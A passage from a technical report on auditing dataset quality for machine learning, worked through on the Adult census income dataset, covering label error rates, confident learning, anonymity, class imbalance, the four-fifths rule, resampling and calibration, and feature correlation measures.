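The most dependable way to estimate a label error rate is to relabel a random sample. The auditor first writes down what each label means, then draws rows at random and obtains a trusted answer for each, from records or from expert reviewers. Reviewers should not see the recorded label, since it could sway them. If x of the n recorded labels turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is p = x ÷ n. A standard 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

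[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Suppose an auditor could check 500 people in Adult against tax records and found 20 wrong labels. The estimated error rate would be 4%, with an interval from 2.6% to 6.1%, or about 850 to 1,990 wrong labels in the whole training set. If a regulator had set a limit of 5%, the auditor could not tell from this sample whether the dataset met it. With 80 errors in 2,000 rows, the estimate would still be 4%, but the interval would run from 3.2% to 5.0%. Precision depends almost entirely on sample size, so 500 rows give about the same precision for a table of 30 million people as for one of 30,000.

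Error rates can differ between labels, and an overall rate doesn't show this. About 120 of the 500 people would be high earners. If 12 of the 20 errors were among them, the error rate would be 10% for high earners and about 2% for low earners. An auditor who expects such a difference can sample more high earners and then weight the results by each group's true share.

ETSI's worked example for label quality reports 7 correct labels out of 10 as 70%. The confidence interval runs from 40% to 89%, so the 70% figure is of little use without the interval.

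#### Using a model to find errors

Relabelling is expensive, so auditors may also use a model to choose which labels to check. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes confident learning as one of the most prominent methods for this. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out the procedure:

1. Divide the data into parts. For each part, train a model on the other parts and use it to predict the probability of each label. No model then makes predictions for rows it was trained on.
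2. For each label, take the rows that have it and average the probability that the models gave it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. For each row, find the labels whose predicted probability reaches their threshold. If there is more than one, choose the most probable. If there are none, leave the row out of the count.
4. Count the rows for every pair of recorded and suggested labels, and scale the counts up to include the rows left out. Rows whose suggested label differs from the recorded one are suspected errors.

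Suppose the thresholds on Adult are 0.65 for "high income" and 0.88 for "low income". If a person recorded as a low earner has a predicted probability of 0.80 for high income, the method flags the label as a possible error because 0.80 is above 0.65. Another recorded low earner, with probabilities of 0.55 for high income and 0.45 for low income, reaches neither threshold and is left out of the count. If 9,000 of 10,000 recorded low earners remain in the count and 450 of them are flagged, the error rate is 5%, and the method estimates 500 errors among all 10,000.

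Each label has its own threshold because models often give rare labels lower probabilities. With a single threshold for all labels, the method might hardly ever suggest a rare one.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. The chance that a person is mislabelled must depend only on their true class. People who belong to a class must be more likely to receive its label than people from any other class. The model's probabilities can be wrong, but they must still fall on the correct side of each threshold.

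Adult probably fails the first condition. Someone who earns $51,000 is more likely to report less than $50,000 than someone who earns $200,000, although both are in the same true class. A logistic regression on Adult is also wrong for about 15% of people, many of whom have an unusual income for their age and job. The method can't distinguish their correct labels from wrong ones. It can also miss errors that follow a pattern, because a model trained on those errors learns to repeat them.

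Tests of confident learning give very different results. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports tests on CIFAR, a family of small-image datasets. On the versions with ten classes, including some with labels from human annotators, the method's estimate of the error rate was usually between 70% and 101% of the true rate, and more than nine in ten of the labels it flagged were wrong. On one harder version, with 100 classes, it estimated an error rate of 34.7% when the true rate was 41.3%.

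Confident learning did much worse on scanned documents. Larson and Leach had reviewed every label in the test set of 40,000 pages and judged 11.8% to be wrong or doubtful. They then applied confident learning with eleven different models, which gave estimates of 2.0% to 6.0%. The flagged pages included less than a quarter of the wrong labels, and about half of the flags were false alarms. The most accurate model gave the lowest estimate, probably because its high score came partly from learning the dataset's mistakes, which left fewer disagreements to flag.

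Results on tabular data are also uneven. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which the performance of even strong systems based on confident learning varied considerably between datasets and kinds of error.

An auditor can still use the method to find errors quickly, but should not report its estimate as the error rate. A safer design is to relabel one random sample of the flagged rows and another of the rest, and combine them:

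error rate = share flagged × error rate among flagged rows + share not flagged × error rate among the rest.

One of Larson and Leach's text models shows why the second sample is necessary. With this model, confident learning flagged 5.6% of pages, and 47.6% of the flagged pages had wrong labels. Those pages account for 2.7 percentage points of the 11.8% overall label error rate. The other 9.1 points came from pages that were not flagged, where roughly one label in ten was wrong.

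Deleting the flagged rows automatically is risky too, because automated cleaning can make a model less fair. *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making* (Guha, Khan and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the rows that common error detectors flag differ by sex, race and age in five datasets. An auditor should break the flags down by group before anyone removes the rows.

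### Coverage and anonymity

ETSI assumed that the Adult dataset should contain the five main race categories of the 1990 US census. All five appear, so coverage is 100%. The coverage formula doesn't use the number of people in each category, so a table with 32,557 white people and one person from each of the other four would get the same score. Schelter and colleagues give the actual split as 85% white and 15% non-white.

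The score also depends on the choice of categories. ETSI asked whether Adult covers the entire US population, but the table excludes everyone under 17 and people with no working hours, such as most retired people. A check based on age or employment would have found these gaps. For a credit-scoring model, the right comparison would be with the people who apply for loans.

A more informative check would list the groups that matter for the system's use, including combinations such as older black women. For each group, it would give the number of people, their share of the dataset and their share of the population the system will serve. It would also set a minimum number of people per group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) compared groups in US census survey data only if they had at least 25 people in the test set.

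A minimum of 25 people per group rules out the least reliable comparisons, but at an accuracy of 80% the 95% interval for a group of 25 is still about 30 points wide. An auditor would need about 250 people from the group to estimate its accuracy to within five points either way. The audit should also name any group that falls below the minimum, so that the people with the least data are not left out of it.

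Small groups also create a privacy problem. A dataset is *k-anonymous* if every person in it shares their identifying details with at least k − 1 others. ETSI used age, race, sex and native country as the identifying details in Adult, and reported a smallest group of one. It gives the example of a 90-year-old Asian man from South Korea, who it says "may exist" in the data. If he does, someone who knew these four facts about him could find his row and read his income label.

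Because k is a minimum, one unusual person determines the score for all 32,561 people, so an auditor should also report how many people are in groups smaller than a chosen size. ETSI gives a risk limit of 5% as an example, which would require groups of at least 20. The 100% risk for a group of one is an upper limit, because Adult is a sample. The man may be the only such person in the table but not in the country, so an attacker who did not know whether he had taken part in the survey could not be sure that the row was his.

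Even a larger k can leave private facts exposed. In another ETSI example, two people share an age band and postcode area, and both have flu. Anyone who knows that a person is in that group learns their medical condition with certainty, although ETSI puts the chance of identifying it at 50%. So an audit also has to check whether the sensitive values within each group differ.

Making a dataset more anonymous can reduce its coverage. A data owner can raise k in k-anonymity by deleting people with rare attributes or merging categories, but this removes the detail an auditor needs to check how the system treats those people.

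### What the 18 metrics leave out

None of ETSI's metrics measures correlation among features. ETSI mentions that storing both age and date of birth is redundant, but gives no general formula for finding such columns. In a case study on jet engine sensors, ETSI asks whether the data violate expected correlations, but answers with the average of completeness, accuracy and consistency.

The metrics don't measure class imbalance directly either. The representation bias metric compares how often two groups receive a favourable outcome, and the two rates could be equal even if only 1% of each group received one. None of the 18 formulas involves training a model, so they can't test whether a model's explanations are stable.

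ISO/IEC 5259-2, described in the previous section, fills part of this gap with its measures of balance. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the standard also gives guidance on reporting data quality. ETSI's list of references includes Part 4 of the ISO/IEC 5259 series but not Part 2.

ETSI concludes that assessing data quality is "not a mechanical process but a context-aware discipline". Its results support this. The Adult dataset scored 0% for confidentiality because its data is not encrypted, which would be a serious fault in a payroll system but is normal for a public dataset.

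ETSI recommends turning the definitions into a *normative* technical specification, meaning one that sets requirements. It also recommends standard test procedures and software that make the results reproducible. Data owners could then check their own datasets and publish the scores. For scores to be comparable, the specification would have to define what counts as missing, which columns identify a duplicate, how to sample labels and which categories coverage must include. Otherwise, one company could report 100% coverage of a list of five groups while another reported 90% coverage of a much more demanding list of fifty.

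## Measuring class and group balance

Label frequencies are among the easiest facts to compute about a dataset, and they affect how to interpret almost every score of a model trained on it.

### Measures of class balance

*Prevalence* is the share of examples that have the label of interest, usually the rarer one. In Adult's training set, 7,841 of 32,561 people are high earners, so the prevalence is 24.1%. The *imbalance ratio* is the number of examples with the most common label divided by the number with the rarest. For Adult it is 24,720 ÷ 7,841, or about 3.2. With only two labels, an auditor can calculate either number from the other.

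*Normalised entropy* summarises the balance among any number of labels. For K labels with shares p₁ to p_K,

normalised entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) ÷ log K.

Normalised entropy is 1 if all labels are equally common and 0 if every example has the same label. Adult scores 0.80, and a dataset with a prevalence of 1% scores 0.08. With many labels, however, the score can be high even if one label is rare. If nine labels are equally common and a tenth makes up only 0.1% of the data, the score is still 0.96. An audit of a dataset with many labels should therefore list the count for each one.

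### Why the number of rare cases matters

Two datasets can have the same imbalance ratio but very different amounts of information about the rare label. At a prevalence of 1%, a test set of 10,000 people contains 100 rare cases and a test set of 100,000 contains 1,000. Suppose a model detects 80% of the rare cases in each. This detection rate is the model's *sensitivity*, s, and its 95% margin of error is roughly

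± 1.96 √(s(1 − s) ÷ n), where n is the number of rare cases.

The margin of error on the detection rate is about 8 percentage points with 100 rare cases and 2.5 points with 1,000. Adding a million common cases would not narrow the margin, because the formula doesn't include them.

Even a mildly imbalanced dataset can have few examples of the rarer class in a particular group. If a developer set aside a random fifth of Adult's training rows for validation, the validation set would include about 1,330 high-earning men but only 236 high-earning women. At a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points for men and 5 for women.

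A shortage of rare cases also makes training harder, as do other features of the data that the ratio doesn't capture. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on imbalanced data, lists overlap between the classes, noisy or borderline examples, and rare cases scattered in small clusters. A dataset with a ratio of 70 can be easy to learn from if its rare cases look very different from the rest.

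### How prevalence changes the meaning of a score

A program that always answered "no" would be correct for 75.9% of the people in Adult's training set. Such baselines can beat trained models. On a mammography dataset that Intharah and colleagues describe, a decision tree was about 97% accurate, but always predicting the most common label was 97.68% accurate.

Prevalence also affects *precision*, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Consider a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a *specificity* of 90%, which means that it correctly answers "no" for 90% of low earners. If π is the prevalence,

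precision = (sensitivity × π) ÷ [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

The table applies this model to 1,000 people with Adult's overall prevalence, and to 1,000 women with the prevalence among women in Adult.

| | Everyone | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High earners | 241 | 109 |
| High earners the model detects | 193 | 88 |
| Low earners it wrongly labels as high | 76 | 89 |
| Precision | 72% | 50% |
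| Accuracy of the model | 87.6% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 75.9% | 89.1% |

The model makes errors at the same rates for women as for everyone else, yet half of its positive predictions about women are wrong. An auditor who compared only sensitivity and specificity would miss this. Accuracy is no better a guide, because a model that always answered "no" would be slightly more accurate for women while detecting none of the high earners.

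Some summary scores also need a baseline. A model that guesses at random has a PR-AUC, the area under a curve of precision against sensitivity, roughly equal to the prevalence. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on financial predictions. One model scored 0.878 at predicting loan repayment, where 80.3% of loans were repaid, and another scored 0.060 at predicting bankruptcy, where 3.9% of companies failed. The second score is much lower, but it is 1.54 times its baseline, while the first is only 1.09 times its baseline.

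### Group size and group outcomes

Three quantities are easy to confuse when an auditor examines balance between groups:

- *A group's share of the dataset.* Women are 10,771 of Adult's 32,561 training rows, or 33%.
- *A group's rate of the favourable label.* In Adult, 10.9% of women and 30.6% of men are high earners.
- *A group's share of the target population*, meaning the people on whom someone will use the system. Women made up about 46% of the US labour force in 1994, but a lender would need to know their share of loan applicants.

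An auditor can check whether a group is under-represented by dividing its share of the dataset by its share of the target population. Women make up 33% of Adult and 46% of the 1994 labour force, so if that labour force were the target, the ratio would be about 0.72. The survey weights could change this figure somewhat, because each row stands for a different number of people.

ETSI lists a "representation bias" metric and introduces it by asking whether particular races or genders are under- or over-represented in the Adult dataset. But its formula, the *disparate impact ratio*, works like New York City's impact ratio. It divides the protected group's rate of the favourable label by the reference group's.

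With women as the protected group and men as the reference group, the ratio is 10.9 ÷ 30.6, or 0.36. ETSI says people often treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible bias, and this is far below that. Deleting 90% of the women at random would cut their share of the dataset from 33% to 5% but leave the ratio at about 0.36. In ETSI's worked example, a screening tool selects 80% of 100 job applicants from one postcode area and 56% of 100 from another. ETSI reports representation bias even though the groups are the same size.

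The ratio shows a large gap in Adult's labels, and chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.38. A model that reproduces the labels closely will also predict high incomes for women much less often than for men. But, as with New York's ratio, auditors can't identify the cause from the ratio alone. It could be differences in pay, hours or occupation, errors in reported income, or how people were chosen for the survey. Adult's ratio also compares incomes that no single decision-maker set, whereas a hiring ratio compares an employer's decisions.

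The result also depends on which label counts as the outcome. If an auditor compared the low-income label instead, the rates would be 69.4% for men and 89.1% for women, and dividing the smaller by the larger would give 0.78. When groups are small, a single decision can change the ratio substantially. If an employer hires 3 of 20 women and 4 of 20 men, the ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 1.

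#### Where the 0.8 figure comes from

The "four-fifths rule" comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal bodies adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. Enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

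A low ratio also doesn't decide a discrimination case. According to National Law Review, the guidelines tell employers how to show that a procedure with an adverse impact is still job-related and consistent with business necessity. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) criticise computer scientists for turning this one part of discrimination law into a general fairness metric and building it into software. ETSI goes further and applies the rule to a dataset that contains no selection decisions.

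The rule's status in the US is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. NT Lakis expects this to have limited practical effect on private employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, also plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

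An auditor can still use the ratio to compare outcomes, whatever happens to the guidelines. But 0.8 was a rule of thumb for deciding which hiring practices to investigate, so anyone using it as a pass mark for datasets would have to justify that separately.

### How the income threshold changes the results

Adult's imbalance partly reflects the choice of a $50,000 threshold. A threshold at the median income of the people in the table would have split them into two nearly equal classes. In 2021, Ding and colleagues tested how much this choice affects research on fairness. Their reconstruction of Adult includes people's actual incomes, so they could create datasets with thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000.

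For each threshold, they trained a model made of many decision trees and measured its accuracy and the gaps between groups on two fairness criteria. *Demographic parity* requires the model to predict high income for the same share of each group, and *equal opportunity* requires it to have the same sensitivity in each group. Accuracy and both gaps varied substantially with the threshold.

Ding and colleagues then tried three methods for making the model's predictions fairer. Achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more at income thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. A researcher who used only the standard Adult labels could therefore have concluded that fairness required little loss of accuracy. At high thresholds, so few people counted as high earners that the confidence intervals for equal opportunity were very wide, making it hard to tell which method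 worked best.

Later researchers changed the threshold or dropped it. *FETA* (2022) used $30,000 because the 2021 experiments indicated that unfairness was most severe around that level. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) used newer census data and predicted the logarithm of income, which requires no threshold.

A fixed income threshold gives a different class balance as incomes change. Ding and colleagues built a replacement for the Adult dataset from 2018 data and kept the threshold at $50,000. About 37% of the people in it are above the threshold, compared with 24% in Adult. When a label comes from dividing a continuous quantity such as income, an audit should report the class balance and the gaps between groups at several thresholds.

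### Whether imbalance is a defect

Class imbalance in a dataset often reflects the setting in which the system will work. Most card payments are honest and most people screened for cancer don't have it, so a dataset with equal numbers of each class would misrepresent those settings. A test set in which half the patients had cancer would score perfectly on any measure of class balance, and a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a precision of 89% on it. In a clinic where 1% of patients had cancer, the same model's precision would be 7%.

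Collecting extra rare cases can still be sensible, because they reduce the uncertainty about the detection rate. Developers then have to record how many they added, so that others can calculate the results at the natural prevalence.

A model trained to minimise overall errors may fail to predict a rare label, which is the usual argument for balancing the training data. Often the problem is the probability threshold for predicting "yes", which the developer can change without altering the data. Many programs set it at 50%, which makes sense if both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the model should predict "yes" whenever the probability p satisfies 9p > 1 − p, that is, when p is above 10%.

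The income gap between men and women in the Adult dataset may be a fairly accurate record of incomes in 1994, but that doesn't make it a good basis for deciding who gets a loan. A lender can use balance statistics to detect the gap, but law and policy determine whether the lender may act on it.

Developers should have to report the class imbalance ratio, but not to meet a pass mark for it. An auditor has better grounds to object if a class's prevalence in the dataset differs from that in the intended setting and nobody has corrected for it, or if there are too few rare cases to measure what the system's users need to know.

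### What resampling does

Many developers treat imbalance as a defect and correct it by *resampling* the training data, usually until the labels are equally common. *Random undersampling* deletes common cases, and *random oversampling* duplicates rare ones. SMOTE, a method from 2002, creates synthetic rare cases. It picks a rare case x, picks one of the five rare cases most similar to it, y, and places a new case at a random point between them:

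new case = x + λ(y − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

If x is a high earner aged 40 who works 40 hours a week, y is another aged 52 who works 60 hours, and λ is 0.25, the synthetic person is 43 and works 45 hours.

Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets, using six kinds of model on each, for a total of 636 comparisons. The results depended heavily on which measure they used.

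| Measure | What it captures | Comparisons in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|---|
| G-mean | Square root of sensitivity × specificity | 83.5% |
| F1 | A combination of precision and sensitivity | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | Chance that the model ranks a random rare case above a random common one | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | Precision across different levels of sensitivity | 34.3% |

G-mean and F1 depend on the score threshold above which a model predicts "yes", whereas the two AUC measures assess how well it ranks cases. SMOTE made models predict "yes" more often but seldom made them better at distinguishing the classes. For two strong kinds of model, random forests and gradient boosting, choosing a better threshold gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE did.

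Some evidence favours SMOTE. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark by Kovács, covering 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC of all four kinds of model tested. The decision tree's average rose from 0.812 to 0.881. But the benchmark didn't include strong ensembles of trees or a tuned threshold. The benefit also seems to disappear with newer models. When Intharah and colleagues applied SMOTE to TabPFN-3.5, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables, its median ROC-AUC fell by 0.017 and its median PR-AUC by 0.032.

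#### Damage to calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. Resampling tends to damage calibration because the model learns that the rare label is more common than it is. A standard measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. SMOTE made the score worse (higher) in 470 of the 636 comparisons.

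In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained a range of medical models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. None of the three resampling methods consistently improved ROC-AUC, and all three raised the median Brier score (lower is better). On a dataset of 45,431 people, 4.0% of whom had undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling left one model's ROC-AUC at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Giving everyone a 4% risk would have scored about 0.038, much better than the resampled model. Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data where possible and adjusting the threshold.

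Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found less harm from SMOTE. Liu measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap between predicted and actual rates across ten bands of probability. On a sample of 8,000 people from Adult, the error was 0.022 without resampling, 0.024 with SMOTE and 0.123 with undersampling. Liu also recalibrated the SMOTE models, adjusting their probabilities to match outcomes in data set aside for the purpose. This reduced their average error across five datasets from 0.061 to between 0.021 and 0.025. The models without resampling averaged 0.052, but Liu did not recalibrate them, so SMOTE may have contributed nothing to the improvement. In simulations cited by Intharah and colleagues, recalibration could not always repair the damage.

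The worst result in Liu's study came from a dataset with 34 rare cases and an imbalance ratio of 70. Undersampling left about 50 training examples and raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small number of examples, because another sample of the same size gave almost the same error. But both samples had equal numbers of each label, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the changed ratio. Data from Andersen and colleagues suggest that the ratio matters a great deal. Undersampling raised the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118 on their largest dataset, even though it had more than 67,000 cases of low blood sugar.

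If a developer has only changed the ratio, a simple formula can correct the probabilities. For a model trained on equal numbers of each label,

corrected odds = model's odds × π ÷ (1 − π), where π is the true prevalence.

Suppose such a model gives someone in Adult a 50% chance of being a high earner. The odds are 1, and multiplying them by 0.241 ÷ 0.759 gives corrected odds of 0.32, or a probability of 24%. Liu found that this kind of correction works for undersampling but not for SMOTE, because synthetic cases also change what a typical rare case looks like. Rebalancing can also change which features are important in a model, and therefore the explanations of its predictions.

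#### Resampling before the split

Some developers resample the whole dataset before dividing it into training and test sets. SMOTE can then create training examples from people in the test set, so the test no longer measures performance on new cases. Intharah and colleagues estimate from a random sample that 37% of applied studies using resampling make this mistake. They also cite a review that found more than 20 studies of premature birth with near-perfect scores, which fell sharply when the reviewers split the data before resampling.

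An auditor can often detect resampled test data from the class counts alone. If 24% of the people in the original data are high earners but 50% of those in the test set are, someone has probably resampled the test set. Among 110 applied studies that Intharah and colleagues read in full, 46 reported results on resampled test data and only two assessed calibration.

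## Measuring correlation among features

The *correlation structure* of a dataset is the pattern of statistical dependence among its features. The extreme case is *collinearity*, in which an analyst could calculate one feature almost exactly from the others. A training algorithm can divide the weight among those features in many ways without changing the predictions, so the weights become hard to interpret. The textbook chapter *Collinearity* describes collinearity as a characteristic of the predictors rather than the outcome, so an auditor can measure it without labels.

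### Measures for pairs of features

*Pearson correlation*, r, measures how closely two numerical features follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²], where x̄ and ȳ are the averages.

The Pearson correlation between two features ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship, but they may still be closely related. For example, if x takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, its square takes the values 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The correlation between them is exactly zero, although x determines its square.

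Extreme values can also dominate r. In Adult, 92% of people have no capital gains, but the 159 people with a recorded gain of $99,999 account for 88% of the column's variance, so any Pearson correlation with capital gains depends heavily on them.

*Spearman correlation* applies the same formula to ranks instead of values. The people with gains of $99,999 then simply have the highest rank, and any relationship that always rises has a correlation of 1, even if it is curved. But Spearman correlation is also zero for x and its square, because the square falls before it rises.

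Neither measure suits categories without a natural order, such as occupation. Software will produce a correlation if someone numbers the occupations from 1 to 14, but numbering them differently would change the result. Harshvardhan and Ranjan (2026) present *smartcor*, a software package that chooses a measure for each pair of columns. They consider ten pairings of variable types and find Pearson correlation correct for only three, yet it made up 92.3% of the correlations in their sample of economics papers from leading journals.

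*Cramér's V* works for categories. It compares the observed number of people in each combination of categories, O, with the number expected if the features were unrelated, E:

V = √[χ² ÷ (n(k − 1))], with χ² = Σ(O − E)² ÷ E,

where n is the number of people and k is the number of categories in the column that has fewer. V ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 and has no direction. It tends to be too high in small samples. For two unrelated columns with 41 and 5 categories, V would be around 0.45 in a sample of 200 people but only 0.035 in one the size of Adult. Some software corrects for this. Harshvardhan and Ranjan also warn against ranking V and r on a common scale, because a V of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5 mean different things.

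Many models need each category as a separate yes/no column (*one-hot encoding*), and correlations between those columns are easy to misread. In Adult, the columns for "husband" and "not in family" have a correlation of −0.48 simply because nobody can be in both categories. *Unequal changes in commuting patterns across socio-economic strata* (2026) treats such values as artefacts. A low correlation can be just as misleading. Every wife in Adult's complete rows is married, but the correlation between "wife" and "married" is only 0.24, the highest value possible when 5% of people are wives and 47% are married.

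*Mutual information* detects any kind of dependence. It measures how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about another:

I = Σ p(x, y) log₂[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x)p(y))].

Mutual information is measured in bits and is zero only if the features are independent. If x is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, the mutual information between x and its square is 1.52 bits, which is all of the uncertainty about the square. Values in bits are hard to compare between pairs of features, so an auditor should also report mutual information as a share of the uncertainty in one of the features. Estimates from small samples tend to be too high, and estimates for continuous features can depend on how the auditor bins the values.

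### Correlated features in Adult

YData's *census report* (2025), produced by a data-profiling tool, gives a value for each of the 91 pairs of features in Adult's training set. By default, the tool uses Spearman correlation for two numerical features and Cramér's V for other pairs. These are the six strongest:

| Pair | Association |
|---|---|
| Education and education number | 1.00 |
| Relationship and sex | 0.65 |
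| Relationship and marital status | 0.49 |
| Marital status and sex | 0.46 |
| Occupation and sex | 0.43 |
| Race and native country | 0.42 |

An auditor who examined only the six numerical columns would find no correlation stronger than 0.17. All the strong dependence involves categories.

The two education columns encode the same information. Each has an entropy of 2.93 bits, and their mutual information is also 2.93 bits. ETSI describes the numerical column as years of education, but *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* correctly calls it an ordinal encoding. The numbers are ranks, with 9 for high-school graduates and 13 for people with bachelor's degrees.

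Relationship and marital status overlap only partially, but more than their V of 0.49 suggests. In the 30,162 complete rows, knowing someone's relationship value removes 1.05 of the 1.82 bits of uncertainty about their marital status, or 57%. YData's tool flags only the first two pairs in the table as highly correlated, so this pair falls below its cut-off.

ETSI's redundancy formula would miss all of these pairs because it counts repeated rows. Adding a second copy of the age column to Adult would leave its duplicate rate at 0.07%. ETSI examined columns in its jet engine case study, where it called three sensors completely redundant because their values were identical or never changed, but it did not apply the redundancy metric to Adult. One of its consistency rules for Adult is that a person who has never married can't be a husband or wife. ETSI found no violations and gave a score of 100%,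 but the result also shows that the marital status and relationship columns overlap.

### Dependence among three or more features

A table of pairwise correlations can miss dependence that involves several features at once. Suppose a dataset records each person's spending in ten uncorrelated categories, all with the same variance, and their total spending. Each category's correlation with the total is only 0.32, but the ten together determine the total exactly.

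The *variance inflation factor*, or VIF, can detect this. An auditor uses linear regression to predict one feature from all the others and finds R², the share of its variance that they explain. Then

VIF = 1 ÷ (1 − R²).

In the spending example, R² is 1 and the VIF is infinite. With only two features, R² is the square of their correlation:

| Correlation | VIF | Increase in standard error | Condition number |
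|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.8 | 1.7 times | 3.0 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 2.3 times | 4.4 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 times | 6.2 |

The VIF is named for its effect on the variance of a regression weight. As *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) explains, this variance is proportional to the VIF and inversely proportional to the number of rows. An estimate from 100 rows with a VIF of 2 is therefore about as precise as one from 50 rows without collinearity, and an estimate from 50,000 rows with a VIF of 50 is about as precise as one from 1,000.

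A universal cut-off for the variance inflation factor (VIF) is hard to justify. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* cites 10 as a common rule of thumb, while SDSU's *Logistic Regression (R)*, a university tutorial that uses the Adult dataset, gives 5. *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results* (2026) reports simulations with 100 to 100,000 rows and VIFs from 1 to 50. With about 100 rows, even a VIF below 2 caused problems, but with 50,000 or more, the estimates remained reliable at a VIF of 50. The study advises against applying fixed thresholds mechanically.

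For categorical features, analysts use a generalised VIF that treats all the yes/no columns from one feature together. In a logistic regression on Adult's complete rows, it is about 116 for relationship and 52 for marital status. A common adjustment for the number of categories reduces these to 1.6 and 1.4, whose squares, 2.6 and 1.9, are below the usual VIF cut-off of 5. The adjustment averages over all the categories, but the overlap is concentrated among married people living with a spouse, nearly all of whom are recorded as a husband or wife. An auditor should report both the unadjusted and adjusted values.

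The *condition number* summarises collinearity across a table of numerical features. The auditor puts the features on a common scale, then finds the largest and smallest variances among their weighted combinations. These variances, λmax and λmin, are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, and the condition number is √(λmax ÷ λmin). If λmin is close to zero, the condition number is large and some weighted combination of the features barely varies, so a combination of the other features closely approximates at least one of them.

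Some analysts omit the square root, which turns the 6.2 in the table into 39. The same data would then fail a limit of 30, although it passes a limit of 10 when the square root is included. *Multicollinearity diagnosis in generalized linear models* (2026) reviewed 100 studies that reported a condition number or a similar statistic and found that 61% gave no threshold. Others used 10, 30 or 100. An audit should state the formula as well as the limit.

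The VIF and the condition number detect only linear dependence. If two columns record independent coin flips and a third records whether they match, any two columns determine the third, but every VIF is 1. Finding such cases requires searching for combinations of columns that determine another column. *Not All Features Deserve Attention* (2025) lists many such combinations for the Adult dataset, including survey weight, relationship, age and education, which together determine race. This is probably a coincidence, because the survey weight has 21,648 different values and most combinations of values in these four columns describe only one person. An auditor could check whether the pattern holds in rows not used for the search.

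A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of a dataset's features, with links between those that depend directly on each other. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) includes one for the Adult dataset, in which many links lead from relationship and age to other features. The links show statistical dependence but don't establish causes.

### Sampling error and multiple testing

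A correlation from a sample is an estimate, so it needs a confidence interval. The strongest correlation between numerical features in Adult, between education number and working hours, is 0.167, with a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 0.18. If the same value came from a sample of 200 people, the interval would be 0.03 to 0.30.

Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. Adult's 14 features form 14 × 13 ÷ 2 = 91 pairs. If none were related and an auditor tested each pair at the 5% level, about 4 or 5 would still appear correlated by chance. A dataset with 500 unrelated features has 124,750 pairs, and more than 6,000 would appear correlated.

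The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Each of Adult's 91 pairs is then tested at the 0.055% level, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. This can be too strict for large tables. The Benjamini–Hochberg method aims to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs to 5%. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank × 0.05 ÷ 91, and flags that pair and all those ranked before it.

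In a table as large as Adult, these corrections hardly matter. A correlation of 0.011 is enough to pass the ordinary test, and 0.019 is enough with Bonferroni's correction. Thirteen of the 15 pairs of numerical features pass both, including survey weight and working hours, whose correlation of −0.022 is too weak to matter in practice. An auditor should therefore select pairs in large datasets by the strength of their association, and use significance tests mainly to avoid reading too much into small datasets.

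### Grouping correlated features

A list of 91 numbers is hard to use, so an auditor can put correlated features into groups. One method is *hierarchical clustering*:

1. Start with each feature in its own group.
2. Find the two groups with the strongest average association between their members, ignoring minus signs, and merge them.
3. Repeat until no two groups have an average association above a chosen cut-off.

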